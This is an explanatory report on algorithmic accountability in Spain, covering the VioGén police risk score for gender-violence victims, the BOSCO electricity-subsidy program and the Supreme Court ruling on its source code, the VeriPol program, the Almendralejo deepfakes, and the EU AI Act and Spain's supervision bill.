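# Algorithmic accountability in Spain: BOSCO, VioGén and the Almendralejo deepfakes

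## The three disputes and the institutions that handled them

Algorithmic accountability is the ability of outsiders to learn how an automated system works, test it, and obtain a remedy when it does harm. Three Spanish disputes have tested that ability, over a police risk score, a program that checks eligibility for a subsidy, and fake nude images of schoolgirls. Only the last involves generative AI.

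The Interior Ministry has run VioGén, the oldest of the systems, since 2007. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer fills in a questionnaire, and the program uses conventional statistics to turn the answers into a risk level on which her police protection depends. Eticas, a foundation that audits algorithms, explains in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* that the program calculates a weighted sum of the answers, using weights fixed in advance, and assigns one of five levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme".

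BOSCO, a ministry program, is simpler still and applies fixed rules. Electricity suppliers use it to check whether an applicant qualifies for the bono social, Spain's discount on electricity bills for households classed as vulnerable. In 2019, the non-profit newsroom Civio found that the program was rejecting people entitled to the discount. The timeline in Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* runs from 2018 to 2025, when the Supreme Court ordered the government to release the source code, the instructions its programmers wrote.

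In 2023, schoolboys in Almendralejo, a town in the south-western region of Extremadura, used an AI app to make fake nude images of girls they knew. These were sexual deepfakes, realistic images made or altered with AI that show a real person in a sexual way. No public authority ran the app, so the girls' families had no ministry to ask for its code. They needed someone to punish the misuse and, if possible, stop the tool.

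### The transparency law and the Transparency Council

Anyone who wants to examine a government computer program starts with Law 19/2013, Spain's transparency law. Article 13 defines "public information" broadly as any content or document, in any format, that a public body holds and that it made or acquired in the course of its work. Article 14 sets twelve limits on access, and a body may rely on one only where disclosure would harm the interest that the limit protects. Several concern matters of state, such as defence, foreign relations and monetary policy. In disputes over code, public bodies have mostly invoked intellectual property, and sometimes public security or the protection of inspections.

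Anyone whose request is refused can complain to the Transparency Council (CTBG), the public body that rules on such complaints. Either side can then challenge the ruling in the administrative courts, with the Supreme Court at the top.

*La transparencia y el código fuente de la inteligencia artificial*, by the Madrid city government's anti-fraud office (Oficina Municipal contra el Fraude y la Corrupción, 2025), describes how the Council changed its position on source code. In its February 2019 ruling on BOSCO, the Council granted access to some technical documents but let the ministry withhold the code, reasoning that copyright protects software as it does literary works. By November 2021, it had taken a different view in a case where a complainant sought the code of a program that drew lots for examination boards in Madrid's education system. The Council held that a public administration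 is not an author under copyright law, and that when a contractor writes the program, procurement law normally transfers the rights to the administration.

A 2024 complaint concerned a program that prioritises appointments at the social security ministry. The Council held that copyright limits what a requester may do with the code but does not prevent them from seeing it. A ministry that refuses access must identify a concrete harm and weigh it against the public interest. The Supreme Court later reached a similar position in its September 2025 BOSCO ruling.

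Authorities do not always release the documents after a favourable ruling. In its management report for 2025, Civio counted 1,266 transparency rulings that authorities had failed to obey between 2015 and March 2025, 324 of them at central government level. Civio is a regular litigant and has an interest in making this complaint, but its dealings with the Interior Ministry over VeriPol support it.

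### VeriPol

VeriPol was a police program for detecting false reports of violent robbery. *Three predictive policing approaches in Spain* (2024), a University of Valencia study of police and prison algorithms, classes VeriPol, but not VioGén, as artificial intelligence. University researchers and a police officer trained VeriPol on 1,122 robbery reports from 2015 (534 true and 588 false), using statistical regression to find the words most typical of each group. According to Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025), words such as "lawyer" and "insurance" made the program more likely to classify a report as false, while mentions of a bus or a number plate made it more likely to classify the report as true. The National Police introduced VeriPol in 2018 and advertised an accuracy above 90%.

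Valdivia García and Sánchez Monedero (2022) pointed out in *Una introducción a la IA y la discriminación algorítmica para movimientos sociales* that a single officer had sorted VeriPol's training reports into true and false, so the program learned that officer's judgement. The Valencia researchers added that police officers write the reports, so VeriPol was analysing the officers' wording rather than the complainant's. The researchers also objected to the premise that 57% of violent robbery reports are false. That premise fits badly with later police figures, which show that police concluded that 2,338 of the 49,702 reports that went through VeriPol in 2019 were false, or just under 5%.

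Civio asked for VeriPol's technical specifications in February 2023. The ministry refused, and after the Transparency Council ruled for Civio that October, it sent links to old press releases. The police stopped using VeriPol on 21 October 2024. The Valencia criticism had appeared about a month earlier, and the EU's new AI law, which treats polygraphs as high-risk, had appeared in July. The ministry cited neither as its reason and told Civio that VeriPol's results had no validity in court. Police use had collapsed well before then, to 3,762 reports in 2022. The timing therefore does not prove that scrutiny ended VeriPol.

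### Data protection and criminal law

Two further routes, data protection and criminal law, matter mainly for Almendralejo. Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, can fine people and organisations for unlawful use of personal data, which includes recognisable faces, and it imposed a fine over the Almendralejo images. Criminal law covers the harm to the girls themselves. Children under 14 cannot be prosecuted in Spain, and juvenile courts deal with suspects aged 14 to 17. Both routes are quicker to use than a dispute over source code because neither requires anyone to work out how the app functions. However, they apply only after someone has misused the images, and they deal with the misuse more easily than with the company that supplied the tool.

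### The EU AI Act and Spain's unfinished law

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on those who make and use AI systems. It applies only to software that meets its definition of an AI system, which depends on inference. According to the Oficina Municipal contra el Fraude y la Corrupción's account of the Act's recital 12, an AI system derives outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions from the data it receives, and can derive models or algorithms from data. BOSCO falls outside the definition because it only executes rules written by officials, which does not count as inference. VioGén's weighted sum is harder to classify.

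The Act bans some practices, including social scoring and, since December 2, 2026, AI systems for making sexual deepfakes. The next tier, "high-risk" systems, includes AI for policing, border control, education, employment and access to essential public benefits. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. They must also register the systems in an EU database and report serious incidents.

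These duties are not yet in effect. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems listed by area of use, such as policing and benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

Each member state has to name its supervisors and set its fines. Spain created its AI supervision agency, AESIA, early, and the government approved the agency's statutes in August 2023. The law that would give AESIA its full powers has moved slowly. The cabinet approved a first draft under the urgent procedure in March 2025, as ESMARTCITY (2025) reported, but did not send a bill to parliament until 26 May 2026. On 8 June the governing bureau of Congress referred the bill to the economy committee, with amendments due by the end of the month.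 The bill was with that committee in August 2026, when the documentation service of the Congreso de los Diputados compiled its dossier. As an organic law, it needs an absolute majority in Congress.

Spanish law requires a statute to define offences before any agency can punish them (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026, *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana*). Until the bill passes, AESIA therefore has no Spanish schedule of offences and fines for breaches of the AI Act. The bill would set fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover for the most serious breaches.

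The text before parliament, the Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), divides supervision by subject:

| Authority | Main areas under the bill |
|---|---|
| AESIA | Education, employment, essential services and benefits, critical infrastructure, and whatever no other authority covers |
| AEPD (with regional data protection agencies) | Migration and border control, and much of biometrics |
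| General Council of the Judiciary (CGPJ) | Law enforcement and the administration of justice |

The judiciary's governing council would therefore oversee a police risk score, and AESIA would oversee a benefits program, if each system counted as high-risk AI. AESIA also handles newly banned practices until the cabinet names another authority, so it would be the first to oversee the ban on sexual deepfake systems.

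Under the bill, AESIA and the other supervisors could inspect systems, order corrections and restrict or withdraw a system that poses a risk. Anyone could complain through a single window at AESIA, which would have ten working days to pass the complaint to the right authority, but the complainant would not become a party to any resulting proceedings. Public bodies would face warnings and corrective measures instead of fines, and officials could face disciplinary action. These penalties would be a weak deterrent in disputes like those over VioGén and BOSCO, where a ministry operates the system.

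### The civil society groups

Outsiders, rather than supervisors, did much of the early work on these systems. One of them, Civio, combines journalism with litigation. It reads the official state gazette every day, files information requests, and sues when authorities refuse. In 2025 it published 18 major investigations and kept six court cases open besides BOSCO. It works on the assumption that a right to information means little unless those who violate it face consequences.

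From 2018, Eticas, a foundation that specialises in audits, repeatedly offered the Interior Ministry a free and confidential internal audit of VioGén. According to Eticas, the ministry welcomed the idea but did nothing. In 2021 the foundation began an external audit, which is carried out without the cooperation of the system's owner.

AlgoRace, a collective of anti-racist activists, journalists and AI researchers, makes a different criticism of algorithms. In its main publication on Spanish systems, a 2022 introduction, Valdivia García and Sánchez Monedero argue that institutions design and use discriminatory algorithms within existing hierarchies of race and wealth, which the algorithms then reproduce. This differs from the usual diagnosis, that the data is bad and better data would fix the problem. Their example is predictive policing. A police database records the crimes that officers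 find, which depend on where they patrol. A program trained on it sends more patrols to the same districts, and the arrests made there seem to confirm the prediction.

This leads AlgoRace to a conclusion that fits awkwardly with campaigns for open code. Writing about EURODAC, the EU's fingerprint database of asylum seekers, the two researchers argue that the real problem is the asylum law the database helps to enforce, so the debate should not centre on transparency or error rates. A perfectly transparent and accurate system could still be unjust. The objection is fair, but it is hard to see how anyone would argue against a particular system without first finding out what it does.

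AlgoRace's text relays Eticas's findings on VioGén and Civio's on BOSCO, including the Eticas audit's criticism that VioGén left migrant women underrepresented. It contains no original investigation of either system. It was published the year before the Almendralejo images appeared, so it does not cover them. In a later talk in Barcelona, covered in Xarxanet's *Decolonizing technology*, AlgoRace again argued that people must combat racism to transform technology.

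### The letter, the register and the official response

In September 2022 Civio, Eticas, AlgoRace and four other groups promoted an open letter to the government about the planned AESIA, and dozens of organisations signed it. In the letter, Fair Trials' *Organizaciones de la sociedad civil reclamamos nuestra participación en la Agencia Estatal* (2022), the signatories demanded a say in the agency's design and aims, and formal channels to the government afterwards. They also wanted AESIA to be independent in structure and membership, and to make algorithms open to audit.

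IA Ciudadana, a coalition that campaigns on public algorithms and works with Civio, describes the official response in a proposal on the government's Portal de la Transparencia. By its account, the state secretariat for AI met the coalition in September 2022 and May 2023 and promised to develop an observatory on the social impact of algorithms, attached to AESIA, in which civil society would take part directly and formally. The 2026 bill sets up a joint committee for supervision, but its members are the supervisory authorities, and the article that creates it has no seats for outside groups.

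The coalition also demands a mandatory public register of algorithms. Nobody outside government knows how many the Spanish administration uses, and journalists have had to discover them one at a time. According to La Marea's *Un registro de algoritmos, el primer paso para una IA transparente* (2025), first published by Civio, the EU database will not fill this gap. The database puts police and border systems in a section closed to the public, and it excludes systems already in use and rule-based programs such as BOSCO.

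IA Ciudadana therefore wants a national register of every algorithm that makes decisions with public impact, whether or not it counts as AI. The coalition wants the register to cover security and borders, with entries that ordinary readers can understand. When a system is withdrawn, its entry should remain and give the reason. The coalition's model is the Netherlands, whose register held more than 600 algorithms by early 2025. It insists that registration be mandatory because voluntary registers list the fewest algorithms.

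In a partial step, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública added an inventory of AI systems to the bill after what it described as numerous proposals in the public consultation. The inventory would cover AI in central government's administrative procedures, including systems below the high-risk threshold, and so reach further than the EU database. It would not cover regions or town councils. Each entry would have to give the system's supplier, user and category, and a later decree would settle the rest.

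The bill uses the EU Act's definition of AI, so it too would probably exclude fixed-rule programs, although one clause refers to "each algorithm or AI system". It has exemptions for national security, cybersecurity, and systems that detect fraud or protect the integrity of benefits. An agency could also leave out a system if publication might conflict with one of the limits in Article 14 of the 2013 transparency law, which ministries have cited for years to withhold source code.

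## VioGén: police risk scores for women who report partner violence, 2007 to 2026

A 2004 Spanish law defines gender violence as violence by a man against a current or former female partner. VioGén tracks these cases everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. The Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025) sets the current police procedure. It reports that by January 2025 officers had used VioGén to make more than 7.1 million risk assessments of over 831,500 women. VioGén had 106,972 active cases in October 2026, according to elDiario.es' *El Sistema VioGén cuenta con 949 casos activos* (2026).

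### From the complaint to police protection

An officer who receives a complaint first searches VioGén for earlier cases involving the woman or the man. The officer then opens a case, which always pairs one woman with one aggressor, and fills in a form called the VPR (police risk assessment). The woman never completes the form. The officer should check her account against other sources, such as the suspect, witnesses, relatives and documents, and must finish the form before she leaves the station. Police must make the assessment even if she does not file a complaint. They have up to 72 hours to correct it before the final version goes to the judge.

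The 2019 version of the form has 35 items, which the officer marks as "yes", "no" or "not known". The New York Times quoted some of them in a 2024 investigation that The Star republished. These include whether aggression or threats have escalated in the past six months and whether the woman has told the man that she intends to leave him.

The score is the weighted sum S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where each w is a fixed weight and each x is 1 if the risk factor is present and 0 if it is not. Fixed cut-offs turn the total into a risk level. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reproduces the cut-offs for an earlier version of the form, VPR4.0, on which the highest possible score was 77.019:

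| Risk level | Score on VPR4.0 |
|---|---|
| Unappreciated | 0 to 9.353 |
| Low | Above 9.353, up to 21.886 |
| Medium | Above 21.886, up to 34.715 |
| High | Above 34.715, up to 45.284 |
| Extreme | Above 45.284 |

Officers can raise the risk level if they see signs of danger that the form does not capture, but they cannot lower it. They leave it unchanged about 95% of the time. Eticas took that figure from a 2014 doctoral thesis, and officials gave the New York Times the same figure a decade later. It does not show whether officers agree with the program or defer to it. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences human decisions, told the newspaper that people should state their own decision before they see the machine's. If officers did this, it would be possible to tell agreement from deference.

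The risk level and all the answers go to the judge and the prosecutor. The program adds a separate notice if the case looks potentially lethal, if children may be in danger, or if the man has a record of violence against other women.

The level also determines which protective measures the police must provide. At the low level, the woman gets a 24-hour police contact number, information about a mobile alarm service and a police alert app, and a referral to support services where appropriate. According to The Star, women at higher levels get patrols near their homes, access to a shelter and police monitoring of the man's movements, and women at extreme risk get 24-hour surveillance.

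Police then reassess the case with a second form, the VPER. For cases at medium risk or above, the first reassessment follows the first court decision on protection and must take place within 15 days. After that, the maximum interval is 72 hours for extreme risk, seven days for high risk and 30 days for medium risk. For low risk, it is 60 days if court measures are in force and 90 days if they are not. If there is a new complaint or a breach of a court order, the officer completes the VPR again.

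### How the form changed

The biggest revision before VioGén 2 was the one that took effect on 13 March 2019, the date given in the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 5/2021, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2021). Since then the program has run two calculations on the same answers. One estimates the risk of another assault. The other, known as the H-scale, estimates the risk of homicide and produces the notice about potentially lethal cases.

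VioGén 2, a new technical platform with a new protocol, replaced the 2019 rules on 30 June 2025. It abolished the "unappreciated" risk level and left four: low, medium, high and extreme. The Ministerio del Interior said the old label did not fit the facts, because some women at that level went on to suffer serious attacks. Eticas had criticised the label three years earlier, when it covered about 45% of active cases. Renaming the lowest level does not in itself move anyone up to medium risk, where stronger protection begins. A more practical change requires police to tell the woman her risk level and the main reasons for it, and to keep proof that they did so.

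On 1 December 2026 the acting interior minister, Fernando Grande-Marlaska, announced another revision of the risk assessment, with indicators such as digital harassment and economic control, according to RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026). The ministry prepared it after analysing dozens of murders and attempted murders, but the next government will have to introduce it, according to Borraz's *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (2026). The 2025 rules therefore still apply.

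### The developers' validation studies

Most of the published evidence on VioGén's accuracy comes from people who helped build it, chiefly Juan José López-Ossorio, a psychologist at the Interior Ministry. Eticas summarises two of the studies.

In the first study, López-Ossorio developed and tested VPR4.0 on 3,907 women who entered the system between 24 September and 1 December 2015. It followed them until 29 April 2016 to see who suffered further violence, and used 60% of the cases to build the model and the other 40% to test it. Such a study can count only violence that comes to official notice, so if a man attacked a woman again and nobody reported it, a low score for her would count as correct.

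López-Ossorio set the cut-offs by three criteria. The lowest cut-off had to miss few women who would suffer further violence, even if that meant many false alarms. Most of the serious cases had to fall in the upper levels. The number of women at each level had to be in proportion to the resources available to protect them.

López-Ossorio, González-Álvarez and colleagues tested how well the H-scale predicted homicide in a 2020 paper. They reported a sensitivity of 84%, meaning the scale flagged 84 of every 100 women whose partners killed them. Its specificity was 60%, so it also flagged 40 of every 100 women who were not killed. The area under the curve was 0.80, which is the probability that a randomly chosen homicide case scores higher than a randomly chosen case without a homicide. Chance would give 0.5 and a perfect scale 1.

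These are respectable results, but they don't show how likely a flagged woman is to be killed. The paper also reported that 19% of the flagged cases were homicides. Given the sensitivity and specificity, that is possible only if homicides made up about a tenth of the test sample. Of all the women who have reported violence since 2007, about 0.03% were later killed, according to the ministry. At that rate, only about one flagged woman in 1,600 would be killed. Flagging 40% of cases would also mean some 37,000 alerts among the 92,000 cases active in 2024. The flag is therefore more useful as a reason to examine a case more closely than as a prediction. The police guide to the 2019 forms, the Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento 2020* (2020), likewise tells officers that a risk assessment is a probability estimate and does not predict the future.

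The protocol recommends that the courts take that closer look. However, *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* (Bolaños, 2026) reports that the units that assess victims were overloaded or did not yet exist in October 2026. The prosecutor interviewed for the article still called VioGén 2 a "good" tool.

### The Eticas audit

Eticas got its first meeting with the ministry only after a member of Congress intervened. After its offers of an internal audit failed, it spent seven months on the external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, which runs a network of survivors. They interviewed 31 women who had gone through VioGén between 2019 and 2021, along with two civil society representatives, and surveyed seven lawyers.

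Of the women, 48% described their experience as negative, 32% as mixed and 19% as positive. More than 80% reported problems with the questionnaire, and 35% had not been told their risk score, Eticas found. All seven lawyers had little trust in the system. Eticas acknowledged that such a small sample cannot represent the hundreds of thousands of women in the system. The participants also came through a single survivors' organisation, and women who join one may have had different experiences from those who do not.

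For the statistical part of the audit, Eticas used the judiciary's public records of women killed by partners or former partners. Between 2009 and 2019, in the regions that use VioGén, 126 of these women had previously reported violence; 55 had received a protection order and 71 had not. Eticas treated the 71 as "false negatives", a term that normally refers to cases scored as low risk in which serious violence followed. However, the records cover court orders and do not include VioGén's risk scores.

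This matters for the audit's claim that women without children "were systematically assigned lower risk scores". The audit based this claim on protection orders, which 48 of the 100 women with children had, compared with 6 of the 21 without. The gap is about 19 percentage points, which Eticas reported as a 44% difference by dividing it by the overall rate. With only 21 women in the smaller group, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if courts treated both groups alike. The gap is a reason to examine the ministry's data, but it does not show that the score is biased.

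Eticas also claimed that VioGén gives only as many extreme scores as the ministry can afford. Resources influenced the original cut-offs, but because the cut-offs are fixed, they cannot be used to ration protection from one year to the next. In the audit's own table, the share of active cases at medium risk or above rose from 6% in 2015 to 13% in 2021.

The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. The ministry refused to give Eticas the data used to build and validate the model, so nobody outside could check whether the score works equally well for different groups of women. But in November 2026 the Transparency Council gave the ministry ten days to disclose the technical incidents recorded in both versions of VioGén (Sánchez, 2026, *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema*).

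### Deaths after a low score

On 11 January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack at their home outside Madrid. VioGén scored her as low risk, and the police accepted the result. She got a restraining order a few days later, but her husband moved to within 500 metres of her home and kept threatening her. When her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help, the lawyer said the police would do nothing because of the low score. Her husband stabbed her to death seven weeks after the assault.

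Hemid was one of 247 women killed by current or former partners between 2007 and 2024 after a VioGén assessment, according to the ministry. The ministry would not release their scores, so the New York Times used judicial reports published between 2010 and 2022. These gave the risk levels of 98 women who were later killed. VioGén had rated 55 of them (56%) as low or negligible risk. "Negligible" is the newspaper's translation of "unappreciated".

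It is tempting to conclude that the score is worthless, but that does not follow. In 2024, 83% of active cases were at the two lowest levels. Suppose there are 100,000 cases with that distribution, that 0.03% of the women are killed, and that the deaths divide as they did in the newspaper's sample:

| Risk level | Cases | Women killed | Deaths per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible or low | 83,000 | 17 | 2.0 |
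| Medium or above | 17,000 | 13 | 7.6 |

Women in the higher group are almost four times as likely to be killed, so the score ranks the two groups correctly. But most of the deaths are in the lower group, because it contains nearly five times as many women. Lowering the cut-off would extend protection to more of the women who will be killed, but also to thousands of others for each death it might prevent.

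The example is rough because it combines the 2024 distribution with deaths from earlier years, when an even larger share of cases was at the lowest levels. The score would look better if the example used the earlier shares or accounted for police protection, which may have saved the lives of some women in the higher group.

The ministry replied that the scores of homicide victims do not give an accurate picture of VioGén's effectiveness. It said that some of the women were killed more than a year after their first assessment, and others by a different partner. These are reasonable objections, but the ministry holds the records that would show how many deaths they explain. The ministry also said it was an "incontestable fact" that VioGén has helped to reduce violence against women, and cited a fall in repeat attacks from 40% of cases to 15%. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how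 much of that fall is due to VioGén rather than other changes in policing, the courts or reporting. Juanjo Medina, a researcher at the University of Seville who has studied the system, told the New York Times that its effectiveness remains unclear.

VioGén also cannot help women the police never hear about. The 247 were a quarter of the 990 women killed by partners or former partners over the same period, and the police had no previous report about the others.

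### How the police collect the answers

Many criticisms from survivors and their lawyers concern the interview more than how the risk score is calculated. Women often answer the questions soon after an assault, while in shock and without a lawyer. One of the women Eticas interviewed had an anxiety attack during the questionnaire and went to hospital. Several interviewees thought the form gave too little weight to psychological abuse. Only about 2,000 of the roughly 27,000 officers who worked with VioGén in 2021 specialised in gender violence.

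Poor answers can produce a low score even if the formula is sound. According to a police report, Hemid was tired during her interview and wanted to go home. Neighbours said the police had not interviewed them. A woman from southern Spain told the New York Times that VioGén had repeatedly rated her low risk because she was too frightened and ashamed to tell the police everything. Her level rose to extreme after she began working with a specialist lawyer. Victims' groups want psychologists or other trained specialists to lead the questioning. *Mejoras en el sistema Viogén y más formación en violencia de género* (Menéndez, 2026) also lists more training among the proposals before the November 2026 general election.

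Migrant women face further obstacles. One told Eticas that the police had refused to take her complaint and said she should go back to her country. She travelled to another city, where officers took the complaint and VioGén rated her high risk.

A woman without legal residence also takes a risk by reporting violence. Under the 2025 protocol, officers must tell her she has a right to apply for a residence and work permit, but they must also report her status to the authority that handles immigration offences. That authority suspends any proceedings against her until the criminal case ends. According to Eticas, she can face deportation if the court does not confirm the violence.

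There is less evidence that the system treats migrant women differently once they have reported. In the homicide records, 46% of the foreign women who had reported violence had protection orders, compared with 43% of the Spanish women. Courts issue these orders, so the figures cannot rule out bias in the police risk score. They also leave out women who were too afraid to go to the police.

### Who is liable for a wrong score

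In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman, who lived near Seville, reported that her husband had punched and choked her. VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later her husband killed her. According to The Star, a court ruled for her family in 2020, finding that the state had neither assessed her risk properly nor protected her.

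The case shows that the state can be liable for misjudging a risk even when its software produced the score. It also exposes a weakness in the safeguards, since the judge was supposed to check the police assessment but relied on it. A single verdict does not settle how much weight an officer or a judge may give the score.

Eticas argued that the law should require independent audits of systems like VioGén. A 2015 Spanish law already requires public bodies to name who will supervise automated decisions and, where appropriate, audit them, but it covers only decisions made without human involvement. The ministry says officers make the final decision. Eticas replied that a score officers leave unchanged 95% of the time is automated in practice.

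### VioGén under the AI Act

Whether VioGén is an AI system under the EU's AI Act depends on what counts as inference. The Ministerio del Interior says the program contains no machine learning and its cut-offs do not change as it runs, but the Act does not require a system to keep learning after release. VPR4.0's weights came partly from statistical analysis of past cases and partly from experts, who doubled most of the weights for 13 indicators linked to homicide. VioGén is therefore more than a set of rules written by officials, but it is still a marginal case because it calculates a fixed weighted sum.

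If VioGén counts as AI, it is very likely to be high-risk. The Act lists as high-risk systems that help police assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, as VioGén does. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. In 2024 Spanish officials told the New York Times that they were exploring a version that could draw on different data sources and learn on its own. That version would clearly meet the Act's definition of AI.

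## BOSCO: the lawsuit over a subsidy program's source code, 2017 to 2026

The electricity supplier has to follow BOSCO's yes-or-no result, whereas a police officer can raise the score VioGén produces.

A royal decree of October 2017 set the conditions for the bono social, and the state secretariat for energy put BOSCO into service that November. The decree set the discount at 35% of the energy charge for vulnerable households and 50% for severely vulnerable ones, according to the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the Supreme Court judgment that ended the lawsuit. A household qualifies if its income is below a limit that depends on its size. The limit can be higher if, for example, someone in the household has a disability or is a victim of gender violence. Some groups qualify whatever their income: large families, people on the minimum state pension for retirement or permanent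 incapacity, and recipients of the minimum living income, a national benefit.

### From the household to BOSCO and back

The household applies to its supplier with supporting documents and the consent of every member over 14. If anything is missing, the supplier has 15 working days to say so. The supplier cannot process an application that still lacks a consent, and it must reject one whose declared family details do not match the official certificates.

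Once the application is complete, the supplier has five working days to enter the household's details in BOSCO, along with any special circumstance such as a disability. BOSCO checks them against government databases, including those of the tax agency and the social security system. Within another five working days, BOSCO shows the supplier whether the applicant meets the requirements for ordinary or severe vulnerability, or reports that it could not carry out the check.

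BOSCO withholds some of the household's data from the supplier. This protects the applicant's privacy but leaves the supplier unable to explain a refusal. BOSCO gives a reason only when it could not carry out the check. Applicants who fail learn only that they do not meet the requirements. They can complain to the consumer services, but the procedure gives them no way to find out which requirement they failed.

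### The errors that Civio reported

Civio reported that BOSCO was refusing the discount to widows who were entitled to it. Some pensions qualify their recipients whatever their income, but a widow living alone on a survivor's pension qualifies only if her income is below the limit. A widow who was refused could not tell whether the program had misread her income, applied the wrong limit or skipped the income test.

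The other error concerned large families. They qualify for the ordinary discount whatever their income, so the supplier needs to check it only if they seek the higher discount for severe vulnerability. Civio found that BOSCO required consents from them that the rules did not. A couple with three children, one aged 16, might have to collect three signatures for an income check they did not need, and a missing signature could stop the application.

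No court has confirmed these errors. The judge who first heard the case thought the claim was unfounded, and the Supreme Court recorded it as Civio's assertion without ruling on it.

In *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019), Civio reported that only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were receiving the discount. The previous government had expected 2.5 million. Civio blamed the software, a complicated process and the lack of information about refusals, but its figures do not show how many people each of these excluded. Correcting BOSCO would not help households that never apply, because the program never assesses them.

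### Seven years of refusals

On 17 September 2018, Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, the results of its tests, its source code and any other document that explained how it worked. The ministry did not reply, which counts as a refusal, and Civio complained to the Transparency Council that November.

The ministry then told the Council that a program was neither "content" nor a "document" and so was not public information. It also cited security, personal data and the risk that someone would copy the program. On 18 February 2019 the Council rejected the security argument, saying the ministry had barely explained it. The Council let the ministry withhold only the code, on copyright grounds.

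Civio received two documents: a functional analysis, which sets out what BOSCO does and how, and a set of test cases, which lists the situations an applicant may be in and the result BOSCO should give for each. Civio could learn from them how officials intended the program to behave but could not check whether the program in use behaved that way, so it went to court for the source code.

| Decision | Intellectual property | Security |
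|---|---|---|
| Transparency Council, 18 February 2019 | Justifies withholding the code | Does not apply |
| Central Administrative Court No. 8, 30 December 2021 | Justifies withholding the code | Justifies withholding the code |
| National High Court, 30 April 2024 | Justifies withholding the code | Justifies withholding the code |
| Supreme Court, 11 September 2025 | Applies, but the public interest outweighs it | Risk exists, but the public interest outweighs it |

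The state's main legal argument was that nobody needs the code to challenge a refusal, because a refused applicant has to prove that they meet the conditions for the discount, not that BOSCO malfunctioned. Those conditions are in the law and the royal decree, which anyone can read. In its 2021 judgment, the court accepted this argument and added that the two documents already showed how the program worked.

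In that judgment, the judge also said that when BOSCO cannot carry out the check, applicants are asked for more documents and are not refused. However, the ministerial order that the Supreme Court quoted requires the supplier to reject the application and give the reason.

### The security reports

The state supported its security argument with two expert reports. The first came from the head of information technology at the Ministry of Industry, whose unit ran BOSCO for the energy ministry. He warned about "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker finds before the software's makers know about them. An attacker who found one by studying the code might work undetected for some time, because antivirus programs and security patches would not yet cover it. They could read or change applicants' records, try to enter the ministry's other databases, use its computers to mine cryptocurrency,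 or impersonate the ministry in scams.

The National Cryptologic Centre, the state's authority on the security of its computer systems, wrote the second report. It concluded that disclosing source code makes any program's vulnerabilities more severe. If the program handles sensitive information, disclosure also increases the risk that an attack will affect national security, public security or the people whose data the program holds.

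Civio later called these arguments "bizarre", which is unfair. BOSCO's records include income, disability and whether an applicant is a victim of gender violence, so a leak could endanger a woman hiding from a violent former partner.

Civio's better reply was that it had asked for the program, not the data. It also pointed out that copyright covers most of what public bodies write, so treating it as an automatic bar would leave little of the right to information. It further argued that BOSCO should have no copyright protection. Spanish law exempts legislation and official decisions from copyright, and in Civio's view a program that turned the rules into code and applied them to each household should be exempt too.

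The National High Court rejected Civio's appeal in April 2024, holding that copyright was enough to decide the case. On 27 November, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a further appeal. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) presents the case as a test of whether a government may hide how programs that decide people's rights work. The Transparency Council, which had by then changed its position on source code, withdrew from the defence.

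At the hearing on 8 July 2025, Civio conceded that copyright applied to BOSCO. It asked for all of the code or, failing that, the part that makes the decision.

### How the Supreme Court weighed the interests

In Judgment 1119/2025, dated 11 September 2025, the court rejected some of Civio's arguments. It held that BOSCO is a computer program, not a regulation or an official decision, and that copyright protects its code. It also allowed the state to rely in court on limits that the Transparency Council had not applied.

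Civio won because the transparency law requires authorities to weigh the harm of disclosure against the public interest before refusing a request. The Supreme Court found that the National High Court had not weighed the security risks against that interest.

Copyright exists mainly so that creators can recover their costs and have a reason to create more. The court considered these purposes much weaker for BOSCO, which the state had written to comply with electricity law and which served a public function outside the market. The ministry could also reduce the risk of misuse by attaching conditions to access, such as a ban on sharing the code or a promise to use it only for limited purposes.

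The security argument was harder to dismiss because the Supreme Court could not reopen the lower courts' finding that disclosure carried a risk, though it could decide the legal consequences of that finding. The Cryptologic Centre had described a risk common to all software. The court reasoned that if such a risk were enough to refuse disclosure, nobody could ever obtain the code of a public program, and the law does not give security absolute priority.

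The court added that BOSCO's code contains no personal data and that outside scrutiny can expose flaws in time to correct them. It gave the example of Radar COVID, Spain's contact-tracing app, whose code the government had published. It also held that the state had not described the risks in enough detail, and that they would be confined to a small system which the state called merely auxiliary. This is the least convincing part of the reasoning, because the Ministry of Industry's expert had warned that an attacker might get from BOSCO into other databases, and the court did not explain why that was unlikely.

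In favor of disclosure, the court gave great weight to the interests of the people who depend on BOSCO. The discount exists to protect households that struggle to pay for electricity, so an error deprives them of a social right. Because the program is automatic, it repeats the same error in every similar case. Applicants get no reasons for a refusal, which makes errors harder to detect and the decision harder to contest.

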